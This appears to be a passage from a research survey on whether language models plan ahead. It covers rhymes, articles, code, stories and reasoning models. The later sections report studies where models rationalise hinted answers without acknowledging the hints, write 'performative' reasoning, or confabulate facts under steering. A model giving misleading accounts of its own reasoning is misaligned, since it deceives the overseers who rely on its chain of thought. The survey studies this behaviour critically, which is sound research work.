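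Jacopin at first presented this as a replication of the Haiku result, but corrected the claim in July 2026. Haiku's plan was at the line break, and in further experiments, intervening at the line break had no effect in the two small models, even when they wrote the whole line themselves. An intervention just before the rhyme shows only that the next word can still be changed. The lack of effect at the line break, together with the carrot couplet, makes it likely that Gemma-2-2B usually chooses a rhyme only when it reaches it.

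One of Jacopin's results conflicts with the larger study. Steering with average differences produced the intended rhyme in under 0.5% of cases for each of 20 rhyme groups, but the same method worked in every model Maar and colleagues tried. Differences in the prompts or in where the vectors were applied might explain the discrepancy. The failure is only weak evidence that small models lack a representation of the rhyme, because the method can evidently work when applied differently.

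### Which claims survive?

The answer depends on what someone requires of a plan:

| Requirement | Open models that meet it |
|---|---|
| Something at the end of the first line determines the rhyme | Nearly every model tested that can rhyme |
| The model stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it from there | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| The wording of the second line favours the rhyme | All 23 models in the regeneration test, but not Qwen-3 in the stricter test |
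| The model represents a particular rhyming word before starting the line | Perhaps Gemma-3-27B |

The claim that planning is universal holds only under the first requirement and, in a weak form, under the third. A model could meet the first requirement by looking up its cue at the last moment. Gemma-2-9B also plans at the line break, so the claim that only Gemma-3-27B does needs correcting.

The case for planning in both directions is strongest for these two models. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break gave regeneration scores comparable to those from steering on the last word. It changed both the rhyme and the wording before it, even though the cue was untouched. Each model could have selected a sound without committing to a particular word, which would still be enough to guide the line towards phrases that end in a rhyme.

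Size alone does not explain which models do this. Bigger models rhyme better and score higher on most of these measures, but Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B, which is about eight times larger, does not. Training a model as an assistant doesn't explain it either, because steering at the line break also works on the base versions of both Gemma models. The cause may be a difference in how Google built or trained the Gemma models, but nobody has identified it. Until someone does, a result from one family of models is weak evidence about whether another family plans its rhymes.

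## Do language models plan outside poetry?

Some language models plan outside poetry, but the plans researchers have confirmed are very short. The best evidence comes from grammar, where the larger Qwen-3 models represent a noun one word early and use that representation to choose the article before it. Researchers have also looked for plans in answers to questions, in code and in stories, but those experiments do less to rule out other explanations.

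### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. Each prompt gave one finished example and then a description that stopped just before the article, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer needs "an" in 105 cases and "a" in 353, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured each article's recall, the share of cases needing that article in which the model chose it.

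All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. Even the smallest model produced the expected noun fairly often when the researchers supplied the right article, so the smaller models did not fail simply because they couldn't produce the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans in the transcoder features active on the last word of the prompt, "is". They classed a feature as planning if it promoted the upcoming noun or its first few letters, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then set these features to zero where a model had predicted the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had predicted the wrong one.

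Zeroing the features made the models less likely to write "an", and boosting them made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to depend on the upcoming noun only when the article should be "an". So there is good evidence that Qwen-3 plans "an accountant", but little evidence that it plans "a bookkeeper".

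The researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance, but boosting them didn't help, so the improvement came from the planning features. The number of active planning features also helps explain the failures of the middle-sized models. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases.

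### Other explanations for "an"

The "accountant" feature might promote "an" by accident. A model scores each token by comparing its final activations with a direction for that token. A feature with activation *z* and output direction *d* therefore adds

$$\Delta s_{\text{an}} = z\,(u_{\text{an}} \cdot d)$$

directly to the score of "an", where $u_{\text{an}}$ is the direction for "an". If the two directions happened to be similar, boosting the feature would produce "an" without any intermediate step.

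Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The test is useful, but a direct effect would also have met their definition of backward planning, because the representation of the noun would still have caused the choice of article.

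A second objection is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase and writes "an" only as the start of that phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. Their appendices include a more direct reply. When they gave the models the wrong article, the best ones still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. If a model stored "an accountant" only as one unit, it shouldn't be able to continue "a" with "accountant" so often.

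The boosting and zeroing experiments measured only the article, so they don't show that the same features also cause the noun. To test this, the researchers steered the models with the planning features in unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, as forward planning requires, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features can apparently produce the noun in many settings, but they affect the article mainly where the sentence already needs one.

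The choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, so English has "an hour" but "a university". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) identifies a direction in the following word's activations that represents this property and causally affects the choice of article. Like Hanna and Ameisen, it proposes that the model anticipates the noun and picks the article to match the noun's first sound.

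### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In their second task, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models small subtraction problems, such as two cats, one of which goes away, and had them continue from "Now, there". The next word should be "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. The two smallest models failed to choose "is" and the 4B model scored just below chance, but the 8B and 14B models were always right. The smaller models could do the arithmetic, since they completed the sentence with the correct number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". As with "an", zeroing and boosting the planning features affected only the less common word, "is".

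The Spanish results were weaker. A model about to write "pulpo" (octopus) should first write "el", while a feminine noun needs "la". Recall for "la" never passed 0.6, and altering the planning features did little because the models had few of them. Those few features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the Qwen-3 models are not very good at Spanish.

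The models are good at Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The researchers wrote ten sentences that led to different measure words. For every pair of sentences, they suppressed one sentence's planning features and injected the other's. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word 20% of the time, and the success rate generally rose with model size, reaching 52%. With the other features frozen, the effects were about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun may promote them directly. Ten sentences are too few to show how widely this holds, but the result makes it unlikely that the models plan only to handle a quirk of English.

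### Injecting words into ordinary prose

All these plans extend one word ahead. To look for slightly longer ones, Hanna and Ameisen went back to the features that had sometimes promoted a particular rhyming word, such as "night", before a Qwen-3 model reached it. They set these features to three, five or seven times their original strength while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Nothing in these fragments would otherwise lead the models to plan for the word.

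In one story, a girl named Mia saw a cat and started to follow it. When the researchers boosted the "night" feature, she instead "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature led to "recurring dream" and "American dream". The researchers checked whether the feature's word appeared, whether the text up to it was coherent, and whether the model had adapted the wording before it. The larger models did better at producing the word and adapting the wording, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of outputs.

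This is suggestive evidence of backward planning over two or three words. The model wrote "in the" because something in its activations favoured "night". But the researchers judged the adaptation by hand, and in almost any sensible sentence containing "night", the words before it will suit it. They describe their uncertainty as rather high, and suggest that the models may simply boost common phrases that end in the chosen word.

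### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested all 23 of their open models on questions with a one-word answer. They matched ten nouns that take "an" with ten that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They steered in both directions, so the ten matches gave 20 noun pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute the steering vectors and five others for testing. They also wrote seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could answer.

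Maar and colleagues steered at a single token near the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Steering made the intended noun more common and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction in every model. It worked fairly well on neutral questions, but when a question strongly suggested the original noun, the new one appeared much less often than it did in answer to questions that called for it. They suggest that the model spreads the planned answer over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough.

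They take the change of article as evidence of backward planning, but the steering vectors make this hard to establish. The nouns in each pair differ in both article and meaning. The average difference between "heart" questions and "eye" questions could therefore include a component that directly promotes "a", along with a representation of the heart. The article would then change even if the noun had no influence on it.

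A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that this worry is realistic. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B subtraction questions whose answer was either 1 or 3, and steered the model towards the other answer each time. When they steered from 1 to 3, the verb changed to "are" in 52.8% of cases, but the answer never changed to 3.

Steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On one question, about seven keys of which four were lost, the figures were 93% and 58%. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so if this was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have carried some information about the number as well as the verb. This is a good control, but it supports planning in only a few questions.

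### Two criteria for planning in code

Programs are a natural place to look for longer plans, since an early line often makes sense only because of a later one. Nainani and colleagues looked for such plans in Gemma-2-2B with the same test they used on the carrot couplet. They took features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from that same output. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature *f* at layer $\ell$ and position *t* counts as a plan for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria.

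The first is future-token encoding. The feature's output direction, $W_\ell[f]$, must promote the later token. If *U* is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, $y_m$ must be among the *K* highest-scoring tokens:

$$y_m \in \text{top-}K\,(U\,W_\ell[f])$$

The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract the feature's direction from the model's activations with some strength $\alpha$,

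$$h_t^\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_t^\ell - \alpha\,W_\ell[f]$$

and have the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output. If a feature promotes the target but has an effect only just before the model writes it, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

Testing every feature would be far too slow. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, which makes about 43 million combinations for a text of 100 tokens. (The paper's figure of 4.2 million appears to be an arithmetic slip.) Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search in steps:

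1. They find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. They keep the features that promote some later token in the output, and group those that share a layer, a position and a target. A group contains about 50 on average.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence. They set aside groups whose suppression produces nonsense.
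4. For each group that passes, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the target.
5. They test the remaining features just before the target, to identify improvisation.

### Sorting a list of tuples

One of the programming problems asks for a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. After writing `return sorted(marks`, Gemma-2-2B continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from 0, so `x[1]` is the second item in each pair, and the code sorts by mark.

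The next token was the comma and the target was the "1", eight tokens later. Nainani and colleagues found features promoting "1" as early as the word "sorted". When they suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket straight away. The shortened function sorts by subject name, so it fails the tests. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was already planning to write "1".

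That is possible, but the earliest of these features is in the model's first layer, where the model has done little to combine "sorted" with the details of the task. Python programmers often write `[1]` shortly after `sorted`, so the feature may reflect a general association between the two. The researchers could have tested this by asking the model to sort by the third value. If the model plans, it should then have features for "2" instead of "1".

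### Results on 60 programming problems

Nainani and colleagues applied the test to 60 problems that the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B had solved from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, but no clear rule for which strategy the model used. It sometimes switched between them from one token to the next.

The other 36 problems got neither label. Nainani and colleagues use "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to the earlier word. In one problem, suppressing features for "for" broke the program, but "for" was in the prompt. They also use "can't say" when suppression ruins the output. In another problem, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks.

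### What the criteria miss and what they wrongly count

The criteria can't detect the shortest plans. They require a change in some token between the next one and the target, but no token comes between "an" and "accountant", so the clearest plan in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments would fail the test. A plan for a meaning that several words could express might also fail, and so might a plan that changes only tokens after the next one. Code constantly reuses names from the prompt, so the "can't say" rule probably excludes many real plans too.

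Some features also meet the criteria too easily. Once the next token changes, the rest of the program usually changes with it. For example, once the model had written a closing bracket instead of the comma, `x[1]` no longer fit. Precursor influence therefore often shows only that a feature affects the next token. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed both criteria even though most of the tokens those features promoted were unrelated to the task. They do not report the effect of suppressing random features with equal strength, which Hanna and Ameisen tested.

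Another of their main examples is almost certainly not a plan. The prompt reads "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, and the model writes the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" to a feature on the word "find" in the prompt. But a language model's activations depend only on the text so far, and "tetrahedral number" comes after "find", so the activations at "find" could not contain a plan for this formula. The feature still passed the test because suppressing it led the model to write a different, incorrect program.

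The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token in this case as "1", but the main text lists it as "2". If the appendix is right, the case should have been classified as "can't say", because "1" was already in the prompt.

Their third example is more convincing. To form the largest number from a list of digits, the model began with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" was active in layer 17 immediately before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a coherent program that only looked for the largest single digit. This looks like real planning, but only a few tokens ahead. The 13 planning cases are best treated as candidates that need a stricter test.

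### Stories and software projects

Jung, Kim and colleagues (*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, October 2026) looked for much longer plans in 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They had another language model divide the stories into 23,355 events and label each one as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. They then trained probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

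For at least the next four events, the probes in every model beat a baseline that used only label frequencies. Unlike Dong and colleagues, the researchers also compared their probes with two text-only classifiers. The probes beat both only for the next event, so everything they could predict about later events may come from the story's earlier text. For example, if two characters have just quarrelled, a reader can also guess that their relationship will change again.

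Steering gave mixed results. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction for a coming event between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share and often ruined the text. The OLMo result isn't evidence of a plan, because the researchers steered at every token, which could have simply made the model write more about relationships from moment to moment. Jung and colleagues do not claim to have found planning, and note that they would need to intervene at particular points in the story to test for it.

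Coding agents edit and test real software over many steps, so they could benefit from still longer plans. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests some number of steps later. They report that the probes beat chance up to about 25 steps ahead. They used AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the model Laguna-XS.2, AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on another.

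This is weak evidence that the agents anticipate their own edits. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, and Silva and colleagues carried each result forward until the next edit, so the program 25 steps later could be one the agent had already written. A probe could also do better than chance by recognising hard tasks, which agents are likely to fail whatever they plan. The researchers checked that probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.5, but that control doesn't address either problem. They say they have not shown that the agents use the information.

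### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the part of assistant training that uses example answers, does not appear to create planning, but it may help a model plan better on some tasks.

Nainani and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 problems they had labelled. It solved all 11 where the assistant version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 where it had planned. If the base model's failures were unrelated to the labels, all six would fall among the planning problems only about 1.3% of the time. The difference is probably real, but the planning problems may have been harder.

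The base model also had features that met the planning criteria. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both a minus sign and "2", and wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right one. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between competing plans. This conclusion depends on criteria that accept some features that are not plans, so the pass rates are better evidence than the proposed mechanism.

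In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, whether base or assistant models did better depended on the task. The base versions of Qwen-3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than the assistant versions at choosing "an". The assistant versions were much better at choosing "is". The researchers think the training data explains this, since "an" before a noun is common in ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Maar and colleagues found that steering changed the answers to neutral questions more in assistant models than in base models, but they saw no clear pattern when the question strongly suggested an answer.

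### One mechanism or several?

The evidence so far favours several mechanisms over a single one. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head, in layer 39, seems to matter most. They still call implicit planning a general mechanism because, in both tasks, steering the model before the target changes the target and the words leading to it. But the same method of intervention could work on both tasks even if the model performs them differently.

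Hanna and Ameisen found a common pattern in Qwen-3, in which features for the planned word activate other features that prepare for it. The features for the planned word are not specific to planning and appear to represent the word wherever it comes up, but the preparation is specific to each task. For example, the 14B model can use "accountant" to choose "an" but writes most of its couplets without preparing for the rhyme. Its English circuits have features for "a" and "an", but its Chinese circuits often have no features for particular measure words. Task-specific preparation also explains why steering towards "accountant" in a story produced the noun without its article.

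Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models develop these piecemeal abilities because they first learn whatever most reduces their prediction errors. Articles occur in almost every English sentence, while rhyming couplets are rare, so a model with limited capacity reduces its errors much more by preparing for the next noun than for a distant rhyme. Ordinary training also does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Hanna and Ameisen expect more planning from models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, since those models have to continue from their own mistakes.

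## Do reasoning models settle the answer before they write the reasoning?

On easy questions they often do. Researchers can read a reasoning model's final answer from its activations near the start of its reasoning, well before the text gives it away. On hard questions the answer usually takes shape as the model writes, and an answer that is readable early may be only a first guess. (Reasoning models are language models that developers train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.)

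A reasoning model that plans in this sense would settle on its final answer first, then write reasoning that leads to it. Researchers test for this in three ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model shapes its reasoning to reach the hinted answer. They train probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts. They also steer the activations towards a different answer and see whether the reasoning changes to support it.

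### Reasoning that fits a hint

Turpin and colleagues ran the hint test in 2023, before reasoning models existed, and found that models did not mention the cues that had biased them, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

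Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint and found that the rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the overall rate was 53.9%. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

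The rate of acknowledgement measures disclosure rather than planning, since a model could mention a hint and still work backward from it. Maar and colleagues count rationalising a suggested answer as both forward and backward planning. But the hint stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it at any step, just as it can look back at the first line of a couplet when it needs a rhyme. The model could therefore reason normally and switch to the hinted answer at the end.

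Two studies looked inside models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would rationalise a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. The probes did about as well as a small language model that read the whole chain of thought. The study leaves open whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

Lindsey and colleagues provide the clearest case of working backward. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem in which it had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. According to the attribution graph, it divided the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.76, so 0.8 would not have looked suspicious. When the researchers suppressed the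 features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

This is good evidence of backward planning, since Haiku computed an intermediate step from the target and the operation that would follow. But the user supplied the target, and the example is artificial. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested. As with the couplet, the graphs don't show why Haiku attended to the hint.

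### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Without a hint, any early answer must come from the model itself. Cox looked for such answers in Gemma-2-9B in a 2025 post, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extended the work to five Gemma and Qwen models with up to nine billion parameters. The researchers prompted these ordinary assistant models to think step by step about questions with two possible answers, and used probes to read the activations at the last token before the reasoning.

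The table gives the average gain in accuracy from reasoning, and the range across the five models for everything else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, the researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version edited to imply the wrong answer.

| Task | Gain from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
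|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Is this sports claim plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Does this follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

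The probes tended to work best on tasks where reasoning helped the models least, but there were exceptions. Reasoning helped almost as much with sports as with logic, yet the sports probes did far better. Of the models, Gemma-2-9B gained the most from reasoning on logic (24 points), but it also had the best logic probe.

The small effect of removing the reasoning shows only that the models can answer without it, though Cox and colleagues take it as direct evidence that models form their answers beforehand. On the logic puzzles, removing the reasoning changed few answers even though the probes predicted those answers poorly, so the models may have worked them out only when they had to answer. The researchers also gave no text-only baseline, which could do well on anachronisms such as a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone.

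In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an external tool such as a weather service. Their probes predicted each model's decision before it wrote its first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 on each of two benchmarks. However, some prompts in one of the benchmarks list no tools, so a probe could score well partly by detecting an empty list.

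A text-only baseline can change the conclusion drawn from a probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of its reasoning, the probes' AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the text. The AUC rose to 0.98 at the end, where the activations may simply contain what the model has just written.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made the best comparison between easy and hard questions. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easy questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

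- from the activations, with a probe that combines many token positions, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance
- by cutting off the reasoning and forcing the model to answer
- by having another language model read the text so far and report any answer it indicated

On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. The average difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did.

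How difficult a question is depends partly on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes could decode the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. A model that was checking a likely answer would also delay stating it, so reasoning that fits this definition may not be just for show, despite the name.

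### Steering towards another answer

Cox and colleagues steered models towards the wrong answer along the direction their probes had found. This changed answers more often than steering equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe direction. The random directions are an important control because strong steering can reduce a model to guessing, and a model that guesses on a two-way question will change its answer half the time.

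The reasoning changed in two ways. Sometimes the model invented facts to support the new answer, which the researchers call confabulation. For example, it wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player, that a bicycle kick is common in basketball, and that Fox had therefore plausibly scored one. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated true facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Of 69 changed sports answers in the 2025 post, a language model classified 31 as confabulation and 34 as non-entailment.

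Confabulation looks like backward planning, since the steps change to suit the answer. Non-entailment, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the steps, is at most forward planning. But many cases in the larger study were neither. The judge labelled 108 of 200 randomly sampled changed answers as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like damage than planning.

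The 2025 post considers another explanation for confabulation, that steering corrupts the model's beliefs about sport and the model then reasons honestly from them. It argues that matching false premises to each other takes too much coordination for corrupted beliefs to explain. This argument is weak for the Fox example, where the first premise is true. Once the model has written "basketball", a constant push towards "plausible" could make it link bicycle kicks to basketball in the next sentence without any plan.

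Esakkiraja and colleagues saw similar inventions in reasoning models. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered towards calling a tool, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. At the highest strengths, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. In one Qwen condition, they agreed on 58 of the reversed decisions, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts or wishes the user had not expressed.

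Both studies have the same weakness. The researchers found their steering directions in activations from before the reasoning began, but kept applying them while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. So the steering could have changed the final answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. To show that an early answer guides the reasoning, researchers would have to alter the activations only before the reasoning begins.

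The results may also not hold for all reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B, they changed hardly any more answers than with random directions, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the reasoning they write.

### A first guess or a commitment?

A model can represent an answer early and still change it. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of Python 3 would print. The probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

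Two probabilities help distinguish a first guess from a commitment. Let $q_k(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer *a* if it is forced to answer right after step *k*. Let $p_k(a)$ be the probability that it ends with *a* if it continues reasoning from there. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.6, *a* is a first guess that further reasoning often overturns. The model has committed to *a* only if both are close to 1. Forced answering measures only *q*. To estimate *p*, researchers have to sample many continuations from the same point.

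Most recent studies use a cheaper substitute. They force an answer at many points in one chain of thought and look for the point after which it never changes:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{the forced answer is the same at every step } j \ge k\}$$

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied this test to 1,276 decisions. The preferred action changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning (median 49%), so these agents usually committed during the reasoning rather than before it. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier.

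*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a similar test on arithmetic, and counted an answer as settled only once the forced answer was correct from that point on. Models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but became less able to as they reasoned, and settled only near the end. A researcher who tested them only at the prompt would have wrongly concluded that they had settled the answer before reasoning.

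Even if a model's final answer always matches its early one, it may not depend on it. Cox's 2025 post compares the model to a good mathematics student who sees the answer at once but still derives it properly. The student would reach the same answer every time, so both *q* and *p* would be close to 1. Replacing the reasoning with a version that leads to a different answer can show whether the model relies on the derivation. If it does, it should follow the new reasoning, but if it has already committed to an answer, it should keep it.

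By this test, many of the early answers in Cox and colleagues' study were first guesses. Their probes predicted the answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet wrong reasoning overturned more than half of those answers in every model. The probes did equally well on answers about social behaviour, but those were much harder to overturn. A probe's score therefore can't show how hard an answer is to overturn.

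*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a larger replacement test, with 28,584 continuations. On easy tasks, models ignored the altered reasoning and gave the correct answer. On hard tasks, they followed it even when it was wrong. How hard the task was for the particular model accounted for 98.8% of the variation the statistical analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. The anachronism results are an exception, because the models followed the reasoning even though they did not need it. Those models were small and had four worked examples in the prompt, which may have encouraged them to treat the reasoning as binding.

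*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that reasoning steps after a model commits to an answer had no apparent effect on that answer, whereas earlier steps often included a different guess that the model later revised. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, DeepSeek-R1 used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy.

### Lookahead that models write but do not use

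A chain of thought can also contain a plan that the model doesn't follow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised good play in it than in chess.

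They ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 chains of thought into a search tree, which lists the moves the playing model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. A person also transcribed 140 of the chains. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly for 75% of them, and most of the others differed only slightly.

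The models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead on average. Earlier estimates for human players were four to six moves, but these were inferred from the moves they played. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often they won.

To find out which parts of the trees mattered, Chen and colleagues fitted four models of move choice. All of them score a position *s* with the same kind of formula, *h(s)*, which rewards central pieces and unblocked lines and subtracts the opponent's. They differ in how they use the tree:

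- The no-tree model scores every legal move by the position it leads to.
- The myopic model does the same, but only for moves that the language model considered.
- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back, assuming that each player picks the best move for itself.
- The discount model mixes the last two. When the opponent is to move, the value of a position is

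$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where *s′* ranges over the replies in the tree. When the language model is to move, the minimum becomes a maximum.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the opponent's best reply makes it worth −5. Move B leads to a position worth 1, which the best reply reduces to 0. The myopic model ranks A higher, and the full-tree model ranks B higher. The discount model gives A a value of 3 − 8γ and B a value of 1 − γ, so it ranks B higher only if γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

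The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. When only one of the two was right, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every language model. With a more general scoring formula, it was zero for ten of them and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may make some use of deeper moves.

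The myopic model can still favour blocking a threat, even though it doesn't look at any reply, since the scoring formula counts the opponent's lines and can give them extra weight. The full-tree model may also be at a disadvantage, because a position usually looks worse after the opponent has replied. A move that the language model examined closely can therefore score lower than one it mentioned only in passing. If language models examine their favourite moves most closely, the full-tree model will tend to predict other moves.

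In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three language models, then had each model choose a move based on what was left. The table shows how often the move changed, a measure that doesn't depend on a scoring formula.

| What the researchers removed | Changed moves in the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
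| The decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
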